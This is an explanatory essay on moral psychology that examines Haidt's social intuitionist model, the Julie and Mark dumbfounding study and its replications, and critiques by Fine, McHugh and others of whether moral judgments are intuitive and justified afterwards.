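# Moral intuition and moral reasoning: are moral judgments made quickly and justified afterwards?

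## The question and the terms it needs

Moral psychology is the study of how people come to see actions and characters as right or wrong. One of its oldest disputes is about the role of reasoning. In psychology, rationalists hold that moral judgments result mainly from reasoning, or from reasons a person already holds. Intuitionists hold that most moral judgments simply come to mind, often with a feeling, and that the thinking people do afterwards mostly serves to defend them.

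Much of the recent argument concerns a story that opens *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt's (2001) case against the rationalists. Julie and Mark, a sister and brother on vacation from college, are travelling in France. One night, alone in a cabin by the sea, they decide to have sex, out of curiosity and for fun. Julie already takes birth control pills, and Mark also uses a condom. Both enjoy it, but they decide not to do it again. They keep the night a secret, which brings them closer. Haidt then asks whether it was OK for them to have sex.

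Haidt reports that most people immediately say it was wrong and only then look for reasons. They bring up inbreeding, then remember that the siblings used contraception. They suggest that the siblings will suffer emotionally, though in the story neither does. Many end up saying something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Psychologists use the term moral dumbfounding for keeping a moral judgment while being unable to give a reason for it. (The interviews behind the report date from 2000 and remain unpublished, according to the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*.) If a search for harm had produced the condemnation, we would expect it to weaken when people found no harm. Haidt's explanation is that something other than reasoning produced it.

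### Judgment, reasoning and intuition

Haidt defines a moral judgment as an evaluation of a person's actions or character as good or bad, based on virtues that a culture or subculture treats as obligatory. Calling someone a daring chef evaluates her, but it is not a moral judgment, because nobody has a duty to be one in the way they have a duty to be honest. Haidt deliberately keeps the definition broad enough to include borderline cases. Few philosophers would count eating a low-fat diet as a moral virtue, but people in some health-conscious circles look down morally on those who eat cheeseburgers.

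Moral reasoning is conscious mental activity in which a person transforms information about people to reach a moral judgment. It has steps, such as looking for evidence and weighing it, and the person is aware of at least a few of them. Gut reactions and flashes of insight don't qualify, because they have only one step.

A moral intuition is a moral judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness. It includes a sense of good or bad, like or dislike, and the person isn't aware of having searched for evidence, weighed it or inferred a conclusion.

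A person who has an intuition is unaware of any steps that led to it, but there may have been some. A verdict that seems to come from nowhere could result from a great deal of unconscious processing, including the application of a rule the person learned long ago. So evidence that a judgment was intuitive is not yet evidence that no principle was involved. Haidt also includes the sense of good or bad in his definition, which makes the link between intuition and feeling partly a matter of stipulation. It is cleaner to define a moral intuition as just a moral verdict that appears without awareness of the steps that led to it. Experiments can then test whether a feeling accompanies the verdict or causes it. A smaller problem is that Haidt's definition of reasoning, read literally, covers only thinking that aims to reach a judgment, but he also applies the term to the search for arguments after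 the judgment is made.

Haidt treats intuition and reasoning as two kinds of cognition. Intuition is quick and effortless, and we are aware only of its result. Reasoning is slower and takes more effort, and we are aware of some of its steps. Haidt stresses that this is not a contrast between emotion and cognition, since he also counts the appraisals within emotions, such as recognizing that an insult was deliberate, as cognition. A fluent speaker can have an intuition that a sentence is ungrammatical, without being able to name the rule it breaks, and feel little or no emotion, while a furious person can still reason step by step.

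### What causes a judgment and what justifies it

Philosophers used the idea of moral intuition long before psychologists did, and for a different purpose. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* traces one school from Samuel Clarke and Richard Price in the eighteenth century to W. D. Ross in the twentieth. This school held that people can know some moral truths without inferring them from anything else. On the account Bedke treats as standard, a truth is self-evident when understanding it adequately is enough to justify believing it. Ross's best-known candidate for a self-evident truth is that a promise to do something counts in favour of doing it.

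Philosophical intuitionism does not require intuitions to be fast or emotional. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, wanted people to reflect carefully before accepting a proposition as self-evident, and he warned against mistaking impulses or the conclusions of rapid, half-conscious thinking for intuitions. Price allowed that feelings accompany the perception of right and wrong, but he thought they resulted from it, so that we approve of an act because we see that it is right. A philosophical intuitionist could therefore reject all of Haidt's psychology, and someone who accepts all of it could deny that there are any moral truths to know.

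Philosophers and psychologists use the word "intuition" differently. Many contemporary philosophers use it for a state in which something seems true to a person, whether or not the person believes it, while Haidt counts intuitions as judgments. Bedke adds that a category based on fast processing would, without finer distinctions, include hunches and impulses that philosophers want to exclude.

We can ask what caused a judgment and, separately, what justifies it. Suppose a juror votes to convict because she dislikes the defendant's face, in a trial where fingerprints and three good witnesses establish his guilt. Her dislike caused her vote, but the fingerprints and testimony justify the verdict even though they didn't influence her. Haidt's thesis is about causes. He says it describes how people make moral judgments, not how they ought to make them, and he cites Jonathan Baron's work on how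 often following moral intuitions leads to poor or even disastrous results in public policy.

### Sentiment and reasoning before Haidt

The case for sentiment goes back to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume argued that moral opinions move people to act and hold them back from acting, whereas reason can establish what is true or false but cannot by itself move anyone to act. He concluded that moral distinctions cannot come from reason alone.

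Hume also used the example of incest, asking why it is criminal in human beings when the same act between animals has no moral turpitude. If the answer is that only human beings have enough reason to see the turpitude, he argued, then the turpitude must already be there for reason to see, and reason has not created it. *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense* gives his own view, that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of." Virtue gives the onlooker a particular kind of pleasure and vice a particular kind of uneasiness, he thought, and people tell virtue from vice by that feeling.

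In *Of the General Principles of Morals*, the opening of his later *Enquiry* on morals, Hume guessed that the final moral verdict depends on a feeling, but he did not think it was a snap reaction. He thought it often necessary that "much reasoning should precede" the feeling, because people have to establish the facts, draw distinctions and make comparisons before the proper sentiment can arise. He compared this to the fine arts, where argument can correct a false taste.

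In the twentieth century, psychologists studying moral judgment shifted their attention to reasoning. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied how children's moral thinking develops, and from the late 1950s the American Lawrence Kohlberg extended this work with an interview that also suited adults. In his most famous dilemma, a man named Heinz has a dying wife, and a druggist has discovered the one drug that might save her. The druggist charges $2,000 for a dose, ten times what it costs him to make. Heinz can borrow only half the price, and the druggist refuses to lower it or wait for the rest. Kohlberg asked participants whether Heinz should break in and steal the drug.

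Kohlberg scored people's justifications rather than their yes or no answers, and sorted the justifications into six stages of increasing sophistication. "He shouldn't, because he'll go to prison" and "he should, because it's only worth $200" are opposite answers, but both belong to the lowest stage. Kohlberg allowed emotion a role in moral decisions, but only as material for conscious thinking in ordinary moral language.

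Elliot Turiel and his colleagues asked children about broken rules, including whether the act would be all right if there were no rule against it. Even young children treated rules against harm and injustice as applying everywhere and as rules no one could change, but they treated other rules as local conventions. In Turiel's account, people think about an act's consequences before they decide which kind of rule it breaks. A 1991 study by Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb seemed to fit this account. Young adults who condemned abortion, pornography, homosexuality or incest also mentioned harmful consequences, while those who saw nothing wrong generally did not.

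Haidt objects that this is only a correlation. The belief that life begins at conception might cause opposition to abortion, or a gut feeling against abortion might cause the belief. He is right, but the correlation supports his reading no more than Turiel's. He also suspects that a stranger who challenges every answer in an interview may push people to reason far more than they would unprompted.

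### The switch and the footbridge

In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which will stop the trolley but kill him. Most people say they would throw the switch but not push the man, according to Scientific American's *Brain Imaging Hints at Emotion's Role in Moral Judgments*.

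Psychologists call such cases sacrificial dilemmas, because harming one person would save several others. They took them from philosophers. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compared two cases. In one, the driver of a runaway tram can steer towards one man or towards five. In the other, a judge can save five hostages from a mob by framing an innocent man. Most of us think the driver should steer towards the one man, but are appalled at the idea of the judge framing someone. Foot started from these reactions and asked what principle could explain them. She answered that the driver must injure somebody whatever he does, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge, however, would injure one person in order to aid others, and the duty not to injure is in general stricter than the duty to bring aid.

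Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, then replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, who would kill nobody by doing nothing. If killing one is worse than letting five die, the bystander must not throw the switch. Thomson thought he was allowed to, so she rejected the principle.

Both philosophers, then, reached a verdict first and looked for the reason afterwards, and neither pretended that the principle had led to the verdict. This differs from rationalisation, which means offering reasons that did not produce the judgment, usually while sincerely believing that they did. The psychologist Joshua Greene cites an experiment in which shoppers chose among several identical items. They tended to prefer the ones on the right, but they explained their choice by the features of the item they had picked.

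### Four claims

It is easy to slide from the story of Julie and Mark to a package of four claims:

1. Moral verdicts come fast.
2. Emotion produces them.
3. People find the reasons they give afterwards.
4. Such verdicts therefore deserve less trust.

Haidt's article defends the first and third claims directly. It partly supports the second, since he counts moral emotions among the intuitions that cause judgments, and it does not assert the fourth. The claims are also logically independent, and varying the details of one example can show this. In the example, a university examiner has to say whether a student did wrong by handing in copied pages.

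Suppose she concluded years ago, after much thought, that copying is wrong because it cheats the other students. Now she judges it wrong as soon as she sees the pages. She feels little, the reason she gives is the one that originally convinced her, and her verdict is as trustworthy as the thinking behind it. Her verdict is fast, but the other three claims are false of it. Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it*, argues that some automatic moral judgments may form this way.

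Or suppose she spends a week on the file without settling on a view, then learns that the student copied from a friend who lost a scholarship over it. She becomes indignant only then, and her indignation decides the matter. Emotion has produced the verdict, but slowly, and the reasons she cites are the facts that made her indignant. If indignation is a fitting response to those facts, it's hard to see why she should trust the verdict less. Some of the philosophers Bedke discusses would go further and say that her indignation presents the injustice to her much as sight presents a colour, and so gives her some justification for believing that an injustice occurred.

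In a case where only the third claim holds, she works slowly and coolly through a sound checklist that a senior colleague once taught her, and reaches the verdict "wrong." When the student's parents ask why, she talks about the value of honest work, which she has never thought about until that moment, and believes that this was her reason all along. She is rationalising, even though both the checklist and the verdict are sound.

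The fourth claim, without its "therefore," can also be true by itself. The examiner might deliberate calmly for a week, reach her verdict because of a report from plagiarism software, and cite that report as her reason. If the software is faulty and the student copied nothing, her judgment deserves very little trust, even though it was slow and unemotional and she gave her true reasons. Restoring the "therefore" would require the further premise that verdicts which come fast, from emotion, or before their stated reasons are wrong more often than the alternatives.

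## Haidt's social intuitionist model

Haidt explains reactions to Julie and Mark with a general theory, the social intuitionist model. In this model, a quick intuition normally causes a moral judgment, and slower reasoning follows if somebody needs a justification. The model is social because Haidt sees moral judgment as a process between people, often over some time, in which reasoning mainly influences others rather than the person doing it. He divides the process into six links, four common and two rare.

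### One disagreement, six links

One of Haidt's examples is a friend telling you how a man called Robert mistreated her. Suppose the friend is Anna, and Robert promised to drive her to the airport but cancelled an hour beforehand, so she missed her flight. She tells Ben, who is friends with both of them.

When Robert's message arrives, Anna has an immediate intuition that he has behaved badly. This is the intuitive judgment link (link 1).

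Ben asks what was so bad about it. Anna now has to look for arguments, and she finds some: he promised, and he knew she had nobody else to ask. This is the post hoc reasoning link (link 2). It takes effort, and Haidt thinks people in Anna's position look only for arguments that support the verdict they already have.

The reasoned persuasion link (link 3) runs from Anna's arguments to Ben's intuitions. Haidt hypothesizes that moral arguments persuade by making the listener feel something new rather than by being logically compelling. On this view, if Ben changes his mind, it will be because he pictured Anna on the pavement with her suitcases, not because he accepted a premise about promises. Haidt gives the large-scale example of Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, which he thinks moved white Americans more through metaphors and images than through logic.

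Anna may not need arguments at all, because the fact that a friend condemns Robert pushes Ben towards condemning him too. This is the social persuasion link (link 4). Haidt thinks that this influence often changes people's private opinions, not just what they say to keep the peace.

But Ben is also Robert's friend, so he makes a case for Robert. The two of them then repeatedly go through links 1, 2 and 3, each trying to trigger a new intuition in the other. Haidt expects some convergence if at least one of them began without strong feelings. If both began with strong and opposite intuitions, as people often do when they argue about abortion, he expects their views to change little, and arguing may even drive them further apart.

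The remaining two links involve private thinking. Suppose Robert has told Ben that his daughter had a high fever that morning, and Ben thinks this over at home. In the reasoned judgment link (link 5), a person overrides an intuition "by sheer force of logic." Ben might reason that an emergency excuses a broken promise, that this was an emergency, and that Robert therefore did nothing wrong. In the private reflection link (link 6), thinking about a case sets off a new intuition that contradicts the old one. Ben might imagine sitting up with the sick child himself and feel sympathy for Robert before he has drawn any conclusion. He can then go with the stronger intuition, or choose between the two by consciously applying a rule.

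Haidt thinks reasoned judgment is rare and happens mainly when the initial intuition is weak and the person has mental capacity to spare. When reasoning conflicts with a strong intuition, the usual result is what he calls a dual attitude, in which Ben says that Robert did nothing wrong but still feels that he did. Haidt allows that people may reason objectively if they have enough time, want to be accurate, and are not trying to defend an earlier verdict, please others or protect their view of themselves. These conditions may hold when someone answers a psychologist's questions about an imaginary druggist, but they hardly ever hold when people gossip. Haidt also names philosophers as one of the few groups who reason well, because they are trained to follow an argument even to disturbing conclusions.

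Private reflection depends on conflicting intuitions. Abortion may feel wrong to someone thinking about the fetus and right when they think about the woman. If neither feeling is stronger, the person goes back and forth, building a case for each side until one side feels right.

Haidt counts four of the six links as involving reasoning, and he holds that three of them (reasoned persuasion, reasoned judgment and private reflection) have real effects on moral judgments. But he denies that people often change their own verdicts just by reasoning privately.

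### Four arguments against reasoning as the usual cause

Haidt gives four reasons for doubting that reasoning usually causes moral judgment. They rest on different kinds of evidence, and some are much better than others.

Haidt begins by claiming that judgment involves both an intuitive process and a reasoning process, and that psychologists have neglected the intuitive one. His evidence comes from experiments on attitudes and first impressions. Flashing a pleasant or unpleasant word, even too briefly for people to notice, changes how long they take to evaluate whatever comes next. Haidt concludes that evaluation has begun within a quarter of a second. People who see as little as five seconds of someone's behaviour form almost the same impression as people who watch for much longer. From this he infers that moral judgment, like other judgment, is mostly intuitive. That is a reasonable guess,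 but people in these experiments didn't have to decide whether someone had a good enough excuse, which is a different task from forming an impression of a stranger.

According to the argument from motivated reasoning, when people do reason about moral matters, they reason like a lawyer defending a client. The evidence comes from research on persuasion and everyday argument. People who expected to discuss an issue with a partner whose views they knew shifted their own stated views towards the partner's before the conversation began. Students with strong opinions about the death penalty read research on both sides, accepted the findings that suited them and scrutinised the others much harder. This evidence is closer to morality than the evidence on first impressions. But biased reasoning can still affect moral judgments. If arguing drives opponents further apart, as Haidt says it can, then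 their reasoning has changed their judgments, though without bringing them closer to the truth.

Haidt's third argument is that people construct their reasons after making a judgment. Richard Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave participants electric shocks, some after a placebo pill that they were told would produce the same symptoms as a shock. The pill group tolerated four times as much shock, apparently because they blamed the pill for their pounding hearts. Only 25% of them said they had made this connection. Others explained their tolerance in other ways, such as by saying they had built radios as a teenager. Haidt thinks people explain their moral judgments in the same way, by drawing on norms from their culture.

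His best evidence for this comes from children. Young children often say that an act is wrong because the person will get punished, which puts them at Kohlberg's lowest stage. But Turiel found that they also say hitting and pulling hair are wrong whether or not anyone punishes them. So the children aren't judging by punishment, the reason they give, but they may still be judging by another reason, such as harm, that they don't mention. Fine adds that people's mistakes about why they tolerated shocks don't show how often people are mistaken about why they condemn something. If conscious reasoning did produce a verdict, a person who cites that reasoning is right about why they reached it.

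If Haidt is right, people are under two illusions. They believe that their own moral judgments come from reasoning, and they expect that refuting an opponent's arguments will change the opponent's mind. Haidt compares the second illusion to thinking that you can make a dog happy by wagging its tail with your hand.

The last argument is that moral action is more closely linked to emotion than to reasoning. Scores on Kohlberg's interview correlate with IQ at .30 to .50, so intelligence might explain why better moral reasoners behave somewhat better. Two studies found no difference in moral reasoning between people who were exceptionally committed to helping others and people who were not. Psychopaths understand the rules and know that they are hurting people, but they don't care. In experiments by Daniel Batson, people who felt empathy for a woman they thought was receiving electric shocks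 generally offered to take her place, even when they could have left.

Haidt also cites patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain behind the bridge of the nose. They still know the moral rules, but they have lost much of their emotional response and make disastrous decisions in real life. They are also a problem for him, because by his own account they handle hypothetical moral dilemmas normally. If feelings caused people's verdicts, we'd expect the loss of feeling to change at least some of them. The whole argument is better evidence about why people act well or badly than about how they judge.

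The model's main weakness, which Haidt acknowledges, is that much of his evidence comes from outside the moral domain. He therefore presents the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. The moral evidence he does have, including dumbfounding and an experiment with hypnotically induced disgust, mostly concerns taboo or disgusting acts, where intuition should be strongest. In *SIM and the city*, Clarke similarly found the case that Haidt and his collaborators made against rationalism plausible but not decisive, and thought that settling it would take more experiments.

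Haidt's other limit, that he is describing how people judge and not how they should, became less clear when Haidt and Björklund (2008) drew philosophical conclusions in *Social intuitionists answer six questions about moral psychology*. They wrote that moral facts exist, but only relative to a community, not for all rational creatures. The philosophy blog post *Psychologists Mangle Philosophy* (2008) calls their psychology unsurprising and accuses them of overreaching. The accusation seems fair, because even if nearly everyone judges Robert by gut feeling, it doesn't follow that whether he acted wrongly is only a fact about their community.

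### Critics and replies

In an early critique published in 2004, the psychologist Herbert Saltzstein and the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff objected that the model has no role for reasoning, reduces social influence to compliance, and ignores how moral judgment develops. Haidt answered in *The emotional dog gets mistaken for a possum* that the model they had criticised, which he named the "possum" model, was a stripped-down version of his theory.

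The 2001 article supports him on all three points. In it, Haidt includes reasoning links, says that other people's judgments often change what a person privately thinks, and discusses development at length. For example, he cites a study of Japanese children who spent a few years in California. Those who lived there between the ages of 9 and 15 came to feel the way Americans do about their friendships, while those who arrived later could state the American norms but never came to feel them. Haidt concludes that moral intuitions are partly innate, and that culture shapes them more through practice and peers than through explicit teaching.

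In *The emotional dog gets mistaken for a possum*, Haidt also accepted that two disagreements were real, one about how much moral reasoning people do and what it is like, and the other about whether moral knowledge originates in innate ideas or in learning and reasoning. Lacewing takes up the question of origins in *Expert moral intuition and its development*, comparing Haidt's emphasis on innate factors with the psychologist Darcia Narvaez's account of how people develop moral expertise. This question matters for the whole dispute because some intuitions, like the examiner's verdict on copying, may have grown out of earlier reasoning.

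Fine supports that possibility with experiments, most of them on stereotyping. She also argues that conscious thinking can intervene before a judgment forms. In one experiment, Thompson and colleagues exposed people to words for good or bad personality traits and then asked for their impression of someone. People with no special motive to be accurate read the traits into the person. People given a motive to be accurate didn't, unless they also had to rehearse a string of digits. Rehearsing digits takes attention, which automatic processes don't need, so Fine infers that the motivated group had been using controlled, effortful thinking to resist the automatic impression.

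In a similar experiment, participants listened to an elderly woman called Hilda describe herself. Those who expected to work with her for a cash prize described her in less stereotyped terms than the others did. They were also slower at a side task of switching off a light bulb, which suggests they were thinking harder about her.

Fine bases her claim that reasoning can turn into intuition partly on a study in which low-prejudice people rated racist jokes. Some of them had reported a gap between how they should respond to stereotyped groups and how they would. These people rated the jokes more favourably when a second task distracted them heavily. People who had reported no gap disliked the jokes equally under heavy and light distraction. Fine suggests that their unprejudiced response had become automatic.

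Fine thinks Haidt can't attribute these findings to the reasoned judgment link, because he describes that link as rare and weak. More than 90% of people report that their responses to stereotyped groups fall short of their own standards, so it can't be rare for people to question their automatic reactions. And the people who disliked the jokes even when distracted showed no sign of a suppressed attitude of the kind Haidt describes.

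Fine's evidence shows that effortful thinking can alter a social judgment before it forms. It is less convincing that reasoning can change the reactions themselves, since people can notice that their reactions fall short of their standards without changing them. The joke study compared two groups at one time, and those who reported no gap may never have had a prejudice to reason away. Her evidence is also mostly about impressions of people and groups, a weakness it shares with much of Haidt's. A published reply to Fine raises the possibility that the higher-order standards people use to correct themselves may be just as intuitive as the reactions they correct. In the research Fine cites, guilt partly drives the correction.

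Haidt's framework can accommodate some correction of this kind, and his later statements allow for it. In *Moral Psychology*, an annotated list of his papers, Haidt gives one of his 2007 principles as "intuitive primacy (but not dictatorship)." According to *Psychologists Mangle Philosophy*, Haidt and Björklund still hold that good philosophical reasoning is possible but rare. That is a consistent reply to Fine, but it doesn't address her point that a person's past reasoning can shape their present intuitions, and none of the model's six links represents that influence.

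Fine and a co-author later made a more philosophical objection. They argued that someone who lacked the capacity to reflect on her moral judgments, and to shape or endorse them, would not be making real moral judgments. Haidt's 2001 definition has no such requirement, but he could accept it and keep his main thesis, because his claim is about how often people use this capacity. The objection would be stronger if he had denied that people can reason privately about morality, but he explicitly says they can.

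### What would count against the model

Haidt's model allows for reasoned judgment and private reflection, so one example of a person who thought alone and changed her mind can't refute it. Critics have accused him, with some justification, of shielding the theory from disconfirmation. The claim that people rarely change their minds this way can be tested by counting how often they do, but Haidt never says how rare he means. If private reasoning reversed one everyday moral verdict in fifty, his model would be safe, and if it reversed half of them, the model would be wrong, but at one in five both sides could claim to be right.

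One test Haidt proposes is to distract people during a moral interview. If reasoning only justifies verdicts people have already reached, distraction should make their reasons worse without affecting their verdicts, whereas rationalists should expect the verdicts to suffer too. If distraction regularly changed verdicts, even where people had strong intuitions, that would count against Haidt. If it didn't, the result would support him less than he suggests, because on Fine's account a verdict first reached by reasoning can become automatic and also survive distraction.

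Haidt also suggests making the interviews more like ordinary life by having participants discuss true stories about people they know, in normal conversation and in front of others. He predicts that their reasoning will then look more obviously post hoc. He expects them to try to change the facts of the story or bring in side issues, take longer to give a first real reason after their verdict, and hardly change their verdict even when the facts change a lot.

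The last of these signs needs careful interpretation. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, separates the information that a judgment depends on from the process that produces it. He describes an experiment by Fiery Cushman about Jenny, who is welding in a sculpture class. Cushman varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed she would burn her partner, and whether the partner was actually burned. People's judgments of wrongness depended on what Jenny wanted and believed, and hardly at all on whether the partner was burned. These judgments responded to the facts, but a quick intuition could be as sensitive to Jenny's intentions as slow reasoning. A better test would be to remove the fact that a person gives as the reason for their judgment and see whether the judgment changes.

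Haidt's idea of a dual attitude leads to a more specific prediction. If Ben reasons his way past a strong intuition, Haidt expects the old intuition to survive, so it should show when Ben is tired or distracted. Researchers could record people's first verdicts and then let them reason alone. Some months later, they could retest those who had changed their minds, this time while distracting them. If the new verdicts usually held, Haidt would be wrong about how little private reasoning achieves. Unlike the joke study, this one would follow the same people over time.

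Reasoned persuasion is harder to test than either of the private links, because whenever an argument changes someone's mind, Haidt can say that it did so by triggering an intuition. Testing this would require varying the logic and the imagery separately, by giving some people a good argument in dry language and others a bad argument full of vivid imagery. If the dry argument persuaded people and the vivid one didn't, it would be hard to argue that arguments work only by making listeners feel something new.

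## Moral dumbfounding and how it has been measured

The standard definition of moral dumbfounding comes from the 2000 report by Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy: "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons." McHugh (2018) points out in *"It's wrong but I can't explain why!" Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* that this definition appears only in the abstract, and that the report gives no rule for deciding who is dumbfounded. Later researchers had to devise their own rules, and the share of people they count as dumbfounded depends heavily on the rule they use.

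A person is dumbfounded only if she keeps her judgment but has no reasons for it. Someone who decides that Julie and Mark did nothing wrong has given up her judgment, so she doesn't qualify. If she says the siblings have put their family at risk and the interviewer thinks the risk is tiny, they disagree, but she has given a reason. She also has a reason if she can't find words for it. And if she refuses to argue because she would rather not discuss incest with a stranger, we can't tell from her silence whether she has reasons.

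In practice these cases are hard to tell apart, because any of them can end with "I don't know, it's just wrong." Haidt describes dumbfounded people as searching for another reason and finding none, but an interviewer can't check whether someone who says she has no more reasons is right.

The words "stubborn and puzzled" in the definition are a smaller problem. Haidt told Sommers (2005) in an interview that some participants were clearly puzzled and a little flustered, but that others said with complete poise that they couldn't explain their verdict. Murphy, the honours student who ran the experiment, called the second group "comfortably dumbfounded." Strictly, they don't fit the definition, because they didn't seem puzzled. Later researchers mostly ignore the two adjectives.

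### Condemning acts that hurt nobody

Haidt had already studied harmless taboo violations, which are forbidden acts described so that nobody gets hurt. In 1993 he, Koller and Dias compared people of high and low socioeconomic status in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and Recife (summarised in Henderson, 2024, *Impact of Religiosity on Moral Dumbfounding*). Some of the stories involved harm, such as one about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him. In one of the harmless stories, a man buys a dead chicken at a supermarket, has sex with it, then cooks and eats it. The researchers asked whether the act was wrong and why, whether it harmed anyone, and whether seeing it would bother the participant. They also asked whether someone should stop the person, and whether the act would still be wrong in another country.

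High-status participants talked more about harm and autonomy and were more willing to permit the disgusting acts. Low-status participants more often cited social norms, purity and community, and more often said that the acts were wrong everywhere and that someone should step in. The cities differed in a similar but weaker way. The groups did not differ significantly in how harmful they thought the harmless stories were, and the differences between them remained when the researchers excluded everyone who had mentioned harm.

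Some people condemn acts that they don't think harmed anyone. That alone doesn't make them dumbfounded. Someone who thinks impurity makes an act wrong has a reason to condemn it, and showing her that nobody was hurt doesn't refute that reason. Henderson therefore suspected that dumbfounding might be less common among religious people, who can more easily appeal to purity.

A 2001 American study by Haidt and Hersh points the other way. In Henderson's account, they asked liberals and conservatives about gay and lesbian sex, unusual forms of masturbation, and incest. Conservatives condemned the gay and lesbian sex more, and they were dumbfounded significantly more often. Henderson suggests that their concern for purity clashed with their concern for autonomy. A simpler possible explanation is that only people who condemn an act can be dumbfounded about it, so a group that condemns more acts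 has more chances to be dumbfounded. Most dumbfounding rates published since have the same problem, because they are percentages of all participants, including those who saw nothing wrong.

### The interviews of 2000

Haidt, Björklund and Murphy gave five tasks to each of the 30 people in their final sample. One was Kohlberg's story about Heinz, which they expected to prompt reasoning. Two were stories they expected to prompt intuitions: the one about Julie and Mark, and one about Jennifer, who works in a medical school's pathology lab, takes home some flesh from a human cadaver and eats it. The other two tasks had no moral content. In one, the experimenter dipped a sterilised cockroach in juice and asked participants to drink it. In the other, he offered them two dollars to sign a paper selling him their soul after death, with a note at the bottom that it was not a binding contract.

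The interviewer then played devil's advocate against the participant's judgment. If a participant condemned the siblings, the interviewer mainly argued that no harm was done and that an act isn't wrong just because it is disgusting. After each task, participants rated how confident they were and how much they had relied on reason and on gut feeling.

At the start, 20% of the 30 participants said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did, a shift of about four people. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, infer from this a dumbfounding rate of 68%, but that figure includes participants who kept condemning the act because they still had a reason. The 2000 report gives no such rate, but compares how often signs of dumbfounding occurred in the different tasks. These signs include saying "I don't know," giving up on an argument, admitting to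 having no reason, and making "unsupported declarations" that just restate the verdict ("It's just wrong to do that!"). According to the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, participants made the fewest unsupported declarations about Heinz and significantly more about the siblings.

McHugh objects that participants were not defending the same kind of judgment in all three stories. Most condemned the siblings and Jennifer but approved of Heinz, and it may be harder to say why something is wrong than why it is acceptable. McHugh also objects that the sample was small and that the study was not peer reviewed. Lund University's psychology department issued it as a report, also called *Moral Dumbfounding*.

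Haidt and Björklund later mentioned a second study, which the 2000 report leaves out. They repeated the design, but had half of the participants do a distracting task at the same time. The distracted participants were dumbfounded more often, but their judgments didn't change and they were no easier to persuade. Haidt predicted this result for a distracted moral interview, but it is weak evidence without the study's numbers.

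### Repeating the interview

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, tried to reproduce the effect and settle on a way to measure it. In their first study, they interviewed 31 students and alumni of two Irish institutions. They dropped the cockroach and soul tasks and added the footbridge case, in which a man called Paul does the pushing. They also changed the Heinz story so that the druggist gets Heinz arrested, to give participants somebody to condemn in this story too. In Jennifer's story, the donors had originally left their bodies for research, but people in a pilot study objected that eating isn't research, so the researchers changed the purpose of the donation to general use by the lab's researchers.

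McHugh and colleagues counted participants as dumbfounded if they admitted to having no reason for their judgment, or if they made an unsupported declaration and then could not give a reason when the interviewer questioned it. One participant said, "It just seems wrong and I cannot explain why, I don't know."

By this rule, 18 of the 31 participants (58%) were dumbfounded about the siblings, 11 (35%) about Jennifer, three (10%) about Paul and none about Heinz. Eleven participants ended up saying there was nothing wrong with what the siblings did. Of the 20 who still condemned them, two gave a reason and 18 were dumbfounded. This is the best evidence that Haidt's description of the interviews was accurate.

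The footbridge results show why Royzman's way of estimating dumbfounding can mislead. About three quarters of participants didn't end up approving of Paul's act, but nearly all of those who condemned it could say why. For the siblings, Royzman's method gives 65%, close to the 58% that McHugh and colleagues counted.

Dumbfounded participants also behaved differently from those who gave reasons. They laughed 2.8 times a minute rather than 1.2, spent 32% of the time smiling rather than 16%, and were silent for longer. People who admitted to having no reason and people who only made declarations laughed and smiled about equally often, which is some evidence that both groups were in the same state. That state could also be embarrassment, which someone might feel after losing an argument about incest even if she had a reason.

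An unsupported declaration such as "It's just wrong" is a poor sign of dumbfounding on its own, because people often say this while they are still thinking. Of the 31 participants, 23 made an unsupported declaration at some point and then gave a reason for at least one of their judgments.

The figures from this one set of interviews differ greatly depending on whether answers or people are counted. The abstract of the 2017 paper gives 17% for admissions and 9% for declarations, which are shares of all 124 answers, including those about Heinz and Paul. But 22 of the 31 people, or 71%, were dumbfounded at least once.

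### Changing one answer option

Interviews take a lot of work, and a participant may say she has no reason just to end an awkward conversation. McHugh and colleagues therefore moved the task to a computer. In their second study, 72 students read the same four stories and a series of counterarguments. On what they call the critical slide, the researchers then asked how there could be anything wrong with the act if it harmed nobody. Participants could answer that there was nothing wrong, that it was wrong and they could provide a valid reason, or, for the story about siblings, that "Incest is just wrong." The researchers counted participants as dumbfounded if they chose the last answer or its equivalent for the other stories.

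Of the 72 participants, 68 (94%) chose it at least once. The rate was 75% for the siblings' story and 62.5% for Heinz's, even though nobody in the interviews had been dumbfounded by Heinz's story. A measure that gives almost the same rate for every story probably isn't measuring dumbfounding, as McHugh and colleagues themselves concluded. A participant who picks "Incest is just wrong" doesn't have to admit that she lacks a reason. The sentence looks like a legitimate answer because the researchers put it on the list, and picking it saves her from typing a reason.

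In the third study, they replaced that option with "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason." Among 72 students, the share of all answers counted as dumbfounded fell from about two thirds to 20%. In a separate sample of 101 people from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the share was 16%.

The students who no longer chose the dumbfounded option mostly claimed to have a reason instead. In the second study, students chose "I can provide a valid reason" in about a quarter of their answers, and in the third, the new group of students chose it in 64%. But in 34 of the 184 cases where students said they had a reason, they only made a declaration or named the act, as in "They are related." Counting such answers as dumbfounded raises the rates to 32% for the students and 24% for the MTurk sample.

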